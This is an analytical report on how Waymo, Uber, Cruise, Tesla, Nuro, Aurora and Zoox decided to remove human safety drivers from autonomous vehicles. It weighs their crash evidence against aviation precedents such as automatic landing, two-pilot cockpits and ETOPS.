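Waymo's worst problems since 2025 have been failures to follow rules, and most caused no crash. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

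Waymo updated its software and in December filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the company said the fix had reached every affected car by 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after the fix. NHTSA therefore opened a further inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked.

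Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Both statements could be true. The first fix may have failed and a later one worked, or the cars may still be breaking the rule without being ticketed. The 25 violations show that Waymo was wrong about its own fix, but not that its cars are worse than human drivers, who also pass stopped buses. A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in January 2026, concerns a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

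The freeway problem followed a similar course. NHTSA counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May 2026. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix. By late July it was restarting the rides (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Paoletto (2026), in *California bans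 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that the department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action.

Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on Route 101, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the human backup has returned. The DMV has not set a date for lifting the ban. It first wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

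Waymo's review has a criterion for obeying the rules of the road, which covers these failures. Without knowing the targets, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars met a weak standard or the tests overestimated how well they would drive. The staged approach allowed Waymo to pull back, which it did in May, but its decision to restart in July relied on a fix that had not solved the problem.

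### The people who stay

Waymo's 2018 application describes two teams that remain involved after the safety driver is removed. Fleet response specialists monitor the cars as they drive, and rider support agents talk to passengers and the police. If a car detects that it has been in a collision, it stops and alerts fleet response, which can call the emergency services and send a team to the scene.

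Neither team can drive the car. California lets companies use *remote drivers*, who control a vehicle from a distance, but Waymo told the state that it had no remote driving function and, for safety reasons, did not plan to add one. Its remote staff are *remote assistants*, who give a car extra information when it meets something it can't interpret. If the car cannot continue, it is designed to find a safe place to stop without human help.

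California's final rules require a special permit for remote drivers but only an ordinary driver's licence for assistants, although the DMV had proposed requiring the permit for both, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Remote assistants can do part of a safety driver's job. They are most useful when the car detects a problem and can wait for an answer. They may catch a good share of the errors that the car detects, but few of the others. For example, a car that classifies a closed freeway lane as open may never request help, and even a specialist who notices the mistake on a screen cannot take the wheel. A safety driver can brake whether or not the car detects a problem.

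Waymo's crash record therefore covers cars with remote assistance and cannot show how they would do without it. Giving each assistant many more cars to look after, or letting the cars resolve more questions themselves, would remove another safeguard. The 271.3 million miles would be weak evidence for that decision because the cars drove them with the safeguard in place, just as supervised miles were weak evidence for removing the driver.

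### Was the evidence good enough at the time?

Removing the drivers has turned out well on surface streets. Serious-injury crashes are far below the human benchmark, and injury rates are lower in all five areas that Waymo reports. These results are hard to attribute to luck, but they don't show that the original evidence justified the decision. The figures from 2020 allow a rough check of whether it did.

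Schwall and colleagues found eight crashes, real or simulated, severe enough to set off an airbag in about 6.2 million miles of driving, nearly all of it supervised. That suggests a rate of about 1.3 such crashes per million miles without a human driver, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.6. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.32. So the evidence in 2020 suggested that the driverless car was about as safe as a human driver, though it could have been less than half as dangerous or nearly twice as dangerous. Errors in the simulation would widen that range.

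The rate in Phoenix since then has been 0.30, which is below the range. Some of that improvement probably came from later software, which the Safety Board could not have assessed in 2020. The later record is better evidence of how Waymo developed its system after the launch than of what it knew beforehand.

The evidence was still good enough to justify a small start. By January 2023, more than two years after the service opened to the public, Waymo's driverless cars had covered only about a million miles. Even at the top of the 2020 range, they would have had about one more airbag-level crash than human drivers over that distance. The same evidence would not have justified a service on today's scale. At 2.6 crashes per million miles, 271 million miles would have meant roughly 350 more airbag-level crashes than human drivers at the Phoenix rate.

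Waymo's first step in Chandler is harder to judge because the company had published so little. It may have had strong private evidence, or it may have relied mainly on keeping the number of cars small.

The case for freeways was weaker. Waymo had an excellent record by November 2025, but the published part covered surface streets, where traffic near a closed lane is usually slower and cars have more time to react. Waymo may also have had good internal results from freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. If so, those tests had the usual problem with supervised miles, and they did not prevent two suspensions within a year. No injuries have been reported from the construction-zone incidents, so crash statistics may end up showing no harm from the freeway decision. Resuming in July was still a poor decision if the main evidence was that engineers had changed the software.

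## How did Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Nuro decide?

In autumn 2017, while Waymo was sending out its first cars without drivers in Chandler, Uber cut its test crews in neighbouring Tempe from two people per car to one. Within six months, one of Uber's cars had killed a pedestrian, although the cut had looked like a much smaller step than Waymo's because every car still had a person in it.

### Uber's second operator

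Before September 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. An operator sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and an "event tagger" in the passenger seat recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the operator. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the federal government, records two reasons for the change. It let Uber run more test cars, and a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs.

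The tablet was decent evidence that one person could take the notes, but it didn't show how many dangerous errors the second person had been helping to catch. Nobody at Uber had the job of finding that out. Its self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

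The unit was also under pressure to show progress. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites New York Times reporting that Uber cut the crews despite some employees' safety concerns and planned to launch a service in Arizona by December 2018. Uber's new chief executive had considered closing the programme. The Arizona team wanted to take him on a ride without a single intervention, according to a Times passage quoted in Boing Boing (2018).

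The cars were not close to that standard. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash* reports that they were failing to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention, while Waymo's cars averaged almost 5,600. That gap is more than four hundredfold, whereas differences in counting can change such figures about fiftyfold, as with Waymo's own numbers. Fortune (2019) reports that other developers, including Cruise, still used two people.

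On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The sensors on Uber's self-driving car detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It discarded its record of her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

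The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and the software did not brake hard when doing so would only reduce the force of a crash. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

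Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. With Volvo's braking off and Uber's own held back, safety depended far more on the operator catching what the automation missed than it would have in an ordinary Volvo.

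The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB found that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to respond, and that this operator had spent 34% of the car's moving time looking down. If every hazard needed an immediate response, and the operator caught every one that appeared while they were looking at the road, they would have caught at most 66% of hazards. If a second person had looked away just as often, but at unrelated moments, the two together would have missed only about 12%, so removing the second person would have nearly tripled the number missed. The real tagger had a laptop to look at and probably looked away more often than this assumes, but a colleague in the next seat would also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

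Uber could have known that its operators' attention was slipping. Every car had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It relied partly on operators to report each other, which wasn't possible when an operator worked alone.

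About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the same operator that it was about to disengage, and the operator took control within three seconds. A test of how quickly operators responded to alerts would have given an excellent result, but it would not have measured how well they caught errors that the system failed to notice, where a person was most needed.

Uber's crash record also gave little warning. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The fleet had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times.

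Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed nine months later, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put the second person back and installed a camera that alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's automatic braking on after solving the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, which it could presumably have done in 2017.

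The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, along with insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona, which had not required an application. Prosecutors, however, found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB also urged NHTSA to make developers submit safety self-assessments, but Motional's 2026 self-assessment still has the word "voluntary" in its title.

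### Cruise's car drives on

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, went much further than Uber. It followed the same permit steps as Waymo, opening a driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for rides from June 2022. In April 2023 it reported that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a similar setting, though a million miles is too few to measure the rate of serious crashes.

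San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the commission approved the expansion of Cruise and Waymo. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. KQED, the local public broadcaster, reported that more crashes and growing public opposition followed.

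On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the sequence in an appendix to a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state:

1. The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at about 18.6 mph. A human driver probably could not have avoided her either.
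2. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors could see only her raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.
3. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision, its instructions were to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.
4. The car drove forward and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped for good only after its wheels turned at different rates, which the software treated as a fault.

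A safety driver would probably have made no difference to the first impact but would almost certainly have prevented the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert human would have noticed a collision and checked before driving on. Cruise's remote staff were no substitute for a safety driver. The whole sequence took less than nine seconds, and according to notes from the company's own review, one remote operator saw and heard the impact and another saw the car already pulling over.

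This was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That mileage was reasonable evidence of how often its cars hit people, but it included almost no cases showing what a car would do after hitting someone.

Cruise lost its permits partly because of how it handled meetings with regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate, found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, and that more than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators that day. Staff planned to let a 45-second video of the dragging "speak for itself", and they didn't mention the dragging to the state or federal regulators. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

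The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account. It states that the footage the department saw ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not disclose any further movement, and that the department learned of the movement from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had played to the DMV.

Cruise showed reporters even less, a clip that stopped before its car touched the pedestrian. Its executives were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that had wrongly blamed Cruise for the initial collision, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege".

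On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). GM reported its quarterly earnings the same day (Fortune, 2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. That conclusion should be treated with caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened their own investigations, according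 to Smart Cities Dive. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work the following month.

The report also did not assess whether Cruise's cars or safety processes had been good enough, so the original decision to remove the drivers never got the scrutiny that the NTSB gave Uber's decision. The case does show how much a regulator depends on a company once the driver is gone. Cruise held the recordings, and the DMV needed to know what had happened to judge whether to keep the permits in force.

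### Tesla's monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, whom it called a safety monitor. Between September and December, chief executive Elon Musk repeatedly promised that the monitors would be gone by the end of the year, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*, a fiercely critical account. Paying customers first rode without a monitor on 22 January 2026, three weeks after that deadline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

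Tesla published no safety case to support the change, so outsiders had to rely mainly on the crashes it reported to NHTSA. There were 14 in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, divides an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. The table compares this rate with three others, using Electrek's figure for Waymo and Gioino's for human drivers.

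| Drivers | Miles per crash | Crashes in 800,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, nearly all with monitors | 57,000 | 14 |
| Waymo, without drivers | 98,600 | 8 |
| Average US driver, minor collisions (Tesla's estimate) | 229,000 | 3.5 |
| Average US driver (NHTSA's estimate) | 500,000 | 1.6 |

Robotaxi companies report many minor incidents that human drivers would not, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety explained in ABC News. The last row therefore doesn't show that Tesla's cars crash almost nine times as often as people do. That reading would also mean that Waymo's cars crash five times as often as people, when in fact they have far fewer injury crashes. Two of Tesla's crashes involved reversing into objects at 1 and 2 mph, and in another the Tesla was stationary when it and a bus collided. Other crashes were worse. One car hit a fixed object at 17 mph, and Tesla amended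 its report of a July 2025 crash to add that someone had gone to hospital.

Tesla's estimate for minor collisions is closer to a fair comparison, but it covers all kinds of roads, and Tesla's robotaxis drive in a city. Waymo is the best match of the three because it reports under the same federal order. Tesla's crash rate was about 1.7 times Waymo's, but with only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, which just includes Waymo's rate. The mileage is also uncertain, since Electrek cites a Tesla figure of 250,000 miles up to early November, while Gioino cites 700,000 paid miles through November. Tesla seldom had ten cars running at once, so its fleet could not have covered the difference in a few weeks, and the two figures probably measure different things.

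The comparison with Waymo is still worrying, because Tesla's cars had monitors on board and Waymo's did not. If the monitors were preventing half the crashes, Tesla's cars would have crashed once every 28,500 miles without them. Tesla may have had a good estimate of how many crashes the monitors prevented, but it has not published one.

Tesla limited the number of people it exposed to the risk. Its head of AI said it was starting with "a few" cars without monitors, mixed in with others that still had them, and would raise the proportion over time. Video soon showed other Teslas, with monitors inside, following the cars that had no monitors on board. Electrek mocked this as moving the monitors to a different vehicle. Following the cars was quite a sensible step in withdrawing a safeguard, since an observer close behind can report problems and help quickly. But someone in another car cannot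 grab the wheel, and escorted rides are not good evidence of how safe the cars are on their own.

Until May 2026, Tesla withheld its crash descriptions from the public federal data, calling them confidential business information. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the released descriptions showed that at least two crashes happened while a remote employee was driving. Both cars had a monitor aboard and no passengers. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and the remote driver sped up, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

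These crashes belong in *h*, the harm that a backup itself causes, rather than among the errors of Tesla's software. They still matter for the removal of the monitors, because a service without monitors may rely more on remote drivers, who must judge speed and distance through a camera feed.

Tesla's driverless mileage then grew fast. In July the company told investors that its cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the earlier rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, they would have had six or seven crashes of any kind. The software had improved a great deal if they had none, but it may not have improved at all if they had six that Tesla did not consider notable.

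*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed a million miles by 3 September, so well over half of those miles were driven in the previous six weeks. That is enough driving to rule out a terrible car but, as with Waymo's first million driverless miles, too little to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

Tesla's Austin fleet now appears to run entirely without monitors, according to an August report, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员*, a machine-written DoNews item, puts that fleet at 54 cars, with about 30 more added in Dallas, Houston and other cities. These figures are approximate because they come from a website that tracks the service from outside.

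### Tesla's customers as backups

Tesla has far more human backups, because its customers serve in that role. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes, while the owner must watch the road and take over when necessary. The car checks that the owner is paying attention. Loosening those checks can lower the share of the software's mistakes that the owner catches, even though the owner is still in the driver's seat.

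In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because NHTSA had found that the attention checks in Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, did too little to prevent misuse. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of it.

Tesla loosened the driver-attention checks in Full Self-Driving. During 2024 it stopped asking drivers to keep touching the wheel as long as the cabin camera showed they were watching the road. That change is defensible, because a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of where someone is looking. But in December 2025 Musk said the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, though texting while driving is illegal in most US states. By then NHTSA was investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the software had run red lights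 and broken other traffic laws.

Letting the software decide when its supervisor may look away is risky because the software may wrongly judge the traffic to be simple, and a driver who is texting is then unlikely to notice in time. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### Nuro takes the seat in stages

Uber no longer develops its own self-driving cars. In its partnership with Nuro and the carmaker Lucid, Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the electric SUV and Uber sells the rides. The partners tested the cars with safety drivers for about a year. On 24 November 2026, they announced that they had begun driving on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with the driver's seat empty.

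GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) describes the steps Nuro announced. The partners first test the cars without a safety driver. The companies' employees will be the first passengers, and the public should follow in the first quarter of 2027. Safety operators remain behind the wheel in Houston, where the partners are also testing.

Nuro had held its California permit for driverless testing since May, so it waited about six months before using it on these cars. In January the partners aimed to carry customers by the end of 2026, but they have let that date slip. The vehicle or the app may simply have been late. But the partners were at least willing to miss a public deadline rather than launch just to meet it, which is hard to say of Tesla.

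Carrying only employees at first is a limited safety measure. Employees have agreed to take part and can report odd behaviour in detail, but they sit in the back and can do little about an error. Pedestrians and other drivers face the same risk whoever the passengers are. This stage keeps mileage low while the company collects its first evidence from driverless trips, as Waymo's small start did. These cars have no public driverless record yet, so nobody outside the companies can judge the decision by its results.

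### Aurora's observer and Zoox's missing wheel

Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 to Aurora, which now develops driverless trucks. On 1 May 2025, Aurora announced that it was hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. About two weeks later, it put an observer in that seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks, because they contained prototype parts. The observer would not drive, and Aurora maintained that the trucks were safe without one.

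In this case a supplier, PACCAR, asked for a person to be put back in the truck. PACCAR gained little from an empty seat and could lose a lot from a crash in a truck with its name on it. The request was also easy to meet, because the truck still had a seat, a steering wheel and pedals. Aurora kept hauling freight with the observer aboard, and planned to drop the observer during 2026 by switching to trucks from another manufacturer, International. An observer who never touches the controls does not directly prevent crashes, so this was a weaker safeguard than an occupied seat might suggest.

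Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has given up that option. Its vehicle has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA approved it to charge for them once state and local authorities agree. The agency has also proposed a rule that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that regulators wrote the old standards for cars with human drivers, and that an automated car does not need a steering wheel. This is true of a car that works as intended. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises with "no data behind" them. Zoox needed stronger evidence than Waymo or Nuro did at the same stage, because a mistake would be harder to correct.

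After their failures, Waymo, Uber and Cruise could put people back in the same cars and go on testing, but Zoox cannot put a driver in its robotaxi. It can test new software in ordinary cars fitted with the robotaxi's sensors, but those cars have a different shape and different brakes, so the results only partly apply to the robotaxi. Zoox can also lower the robotaxi's speed, shrink its operating domain or take it off the road. Amazon hopes to build as many as 10,000 robotaxis a year, and each of those three measures will become more expensive as it builds more.

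## What did aviation require before pilots could check less, and why does it still require two of them?

Airlines were handing pilots' work to machines decades before the first robotaxi, but regulators had to agree before a person could stop checking. Since the 1960s, regulators have let pilots land without seeing the runway, let airlines drop the flight engineer, and let twin-engined jets fly hours from the nearest airport. They have not let one pilot fly an airliner alone for hours while the other sleeps. A 2025 study for the European regulator concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty.

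### Landing without seeing the runway

An instrument landing system guides an aircraft towards the runway with two radio beams, one for direction and one for height. In the 1940s the beams were accurate enough to guide it down to about 200 feet. The pilot then had to see the runway and land by hand, or climb away, so fog could divert a whole morning's flights to other airports.

The British government set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit after the war to solve this. *Blind Landing*, by the unit's superintendent, Charnley, explains that the early system followed the radio beams and then switched to magnetic cables and a radio altimeter for the last part of the descent. The unit aimed for no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, which would make the system about ten times as safe as pilots of the time, who had roughly one per million.

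No trial could show this directly. By October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 automatic landings. Even if none had ended in an accident, the rule of three would only put the accident rate below about 1 in 670 landings. Demonstrating the target rate that way would take 30 million landings without an accident. The Trident, the British jet that brought automatic landing into airline service, had made about 50,000 automatic landings by 1980.

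Engineers instead split the risk into two parts they could estimate: the chance that the equipment would fail, and the chance that it would work but still land the aircraft in the wrong place.

The Trident carried three control channels, and the system shut out any channel that disagreed with the other two. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. A single channel would fail a thousand times as often as the target allowed. With three channels, two have to fail in the same landing, and the chance of that is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 1 in 33 million. This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, so the Trident's designers gave them no common parts.

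Accuracy is easier to study because every landing gives a measurement, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an aircraft's outer wheels are 18 feet from its centreline and must touch down within 70 feet of the runway's centreline. The aircraft can therefore land up to 52 feet off centre. If its sideways error follows a normal distribution, a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 52 feet corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.6 feet. A hundred landings are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 14%.

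The assumed distribution may be wrong about very large errors, because a hundred ordinary landings may not include the gust or distorted guidance beam that causes one. Engineers therefore simulate thousands of landings with different winds, aircraft weights and beam errors, and check that the simulator produces the same scatter as the real landings.

A watching pilot has little effect on this evidence, because as long as the pilot leaves the controls alone, a landing in clear weather shows where the aircraft would have touched down in fog. British European Airways had been landing its Tridents automatically with passengers since 1965, but according to *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971), the captain still had to see the runway from at least 100 feet to monitor the rest of the landing. The airline used flight recorder data from these landings to argue for lowering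 that limit. The recorders sampled 64 variables, according to MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident*.

Regulators lowered the height in steps. The visibility figures below are typical and have varied over time.

| Stage | Pilot must see the runway by | Visibility along the runway | If the system fails close to the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I | 200 ft | 550 m | The pilot is already flying by hand or takes over |
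| Category II | 100 ft | 300–400 m | The pilot takes over |
| Category III, "fail-passive" | 50 ft | About 200 m | The system lets go without upsetting the aircraft, and the pilot takes over |
| Category III, "fail-operational" | No set height | As low as 50–75 m | The remaining channels finish the landing |

Airlines moved through these steps separately. Australian Aviation reported, for example, that Qantas's 747s went from 100 feet and 350 metres to 20 feet and 200 metres at five airports. The requirements also changed with experience. International practice at first required a fail-operational system for any landing in less than 400 metres of visibility. Brown and Gurney pointed out in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* that this requirement was nearly a decade old and that engineers had since learned a lot about fog and cockpit equipment. Regulators now accept simpler systems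 for part of that range.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets numerical limits on landing accuracy in its Advisory Circular 120-28D. Across the expected conditions, the chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway must be no more than one in a million. The same limit applies to landing more than 2,700 feet along it, or with a wheel more than 70 feet from the centreline. The European specification, CS-AWO, sets similar limits and adds a test with one factor, such as the wind, at its worst permitted value. In that test, the chance may rise to one in 100,000. Many landings outside these limits would hurt nobody, so the rate of fatal accidents can be much lower than these figures.

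Besides having a certified aircraft, an airline new to these landings should complete at least 100 successful ones in normal service, under the FAA's guidance. It must also train its crews and maintain the equipment to a set standard. If a channel is out of order before the approach, the crew goes back to a higher minimum. The crew can therefore restore the safeguard for a single flight, which is much harder to do with a robotaxi's safety driver.

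Automatic landing removed a look through the window, but both pilots stayed in their seats, watching the instruments and ready to climb away.

### The flight engineer

Most large jets of the 1970s also carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s. In 1980 the FAA approved a larger DC-9 for two pilots, and Boeing and Airbus were planning two-pilot cockpits for even bigger aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) threatened a national strike in response, and President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in 1981 to settle the dispute over crew size.

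The task force could compare accident records because airlines had already been flying jets without the third person for about 15 years. It found no sign that jets with two pilots were less safe than jets with three people in the cockpit. The comparison was imperfect because two-pilot jets were smaller and flew shorter routes. Most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so measuring accidents per hour rather than per flight makes these jets look less safe. United had carried a third person on 737s that other airlines flew with two, which came close to a controlled experiment.

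The other evidence concerned workload. Manufacturers timed the crew's tasks and compared the totals with those in older cockpits. Test crews flew busy schedules with simulated faults. In the new designs, computers did much of the flight engineer's monitoring and displayed only what the pilots needed. This was good evidence that two people could do the work, but it didn't show how many of the pilots' mistakes the engineer had been catching.

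The pilots' union, ALPA, objected mainly because a third crew member could look out for other aircraft in crowded airspace, help in an emergency and take on some of the work if a pilot fell ill. The union also had jobs to protect, though that doesn't make its objections wrong. In July 1981 the task force concluded that safety did not require a third crew member, and the union accepted the result. The Boeing 767 entered service the next year with two pilots, although the Australian airline Ansett still ordered its 767s with a flight engineer's station.

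Jets designed for two pilots have had far fewer fatal accidents per flight than the three-crew jets they replaced. This rules out any large harm from removing the flight engineer, but it doesn't show that engineers caught no problems, because engines, navigation and training improved over the same years. Automatic collision warnings, which airlines adopted from around 1990, also took over part of the lookout that the union had worried about losing.

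### Twin-engined jets over the ocean

For decades, the FAA required twin-engined airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, at the speed they could fly on one engine. This conservative rule made routes across the Atlantic longer, but it reduced the risk of the second engine failing before the aircraft could land.

In 1985 the FAA began to relax its limit on how far twin-engined aircraft could fly from an airport, under rules known as ETOPS (extended-range operations with twin-engined aircraft). Permission depended largely on how often the aircraft's type of engine shut down in flight. The FAA allowed 120 minutes from an airport at first, 180 from 1988, and longer times later. The table gives the FAA's shutdown limits for the worldwide fleet of an aircraft type. The last column assumes that engines fail independently and uses 240 minutes as the example for the longest flights.

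| Permitted distance from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance that the second engine stops on the way there |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The longer an aircraft may have to fly on one engine, the safer that flight has to be. This risk arises only if the other engine has already failed. On a seven-hour flight at the 180-minute limit, the chance that either engine stops is about 1 in 3,600, so the chance of losing both is about 1 in 60 million. The second figure slightly overstates the risk, because the aircraft is that far from an airport for only part of the flight.

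Engine shutdowns are rare for any one aircraft but common enough across a fleet to measure. A hundred twin-engined jets flying 4,000 hours a year each accumulate 800,000 engine hours. At the maximum shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute approval, they would have 16 shutdowns a year, so a doubling of the rate would show up within a year or so. When one engine stops, the other brings the aircraft home and the shutdown is still recorded, whereas a safety driver who brakes early prevents the event that an investigator would want to count.

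The assumption that engines fail independently is again doubtful, since bad fuel or a maintenance error can stop both. ETOPS rules therefore restrict airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit. In 2001, faulty maintenance on one engine led to a fuel leak on an Air Transat jet during an ETOPS flight. The crew fed fuel from the good side into the leak until the jet ran out and both engines stopped. The pilots glided to the Azores, and nobody died. No engine shutdown rate would have predicted the event, and two pilots had failed to catch the mistake.

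Airlines must keep tracking engine shutdowns after approval and investigate if the rate rises too far. The regulator can also shorten the permitted distance. In 2018, after some Rolls-Royce engines on Boeing 787s developed cracked compressor blades, the FAA cut the limit for those aircraft from 330 minutes to 140.

The FAA has also accepted less service experience over time. The first ETOPS aircraft needed a year or more of airline flying before approval. In 1995, the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes as it entered service, based on its design and an unusually long test programme. The later record has been good, but the FAA had relied on tests much like those a robotaxi company has before its first driverless mile.

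### One pilot awake

European rules require two pilots at the controls of any commercial aircraft that is a jet or has more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which the plane carries only two pilots and one can sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Airbus has worked with Cathay Pacific on flying the A350 this way.

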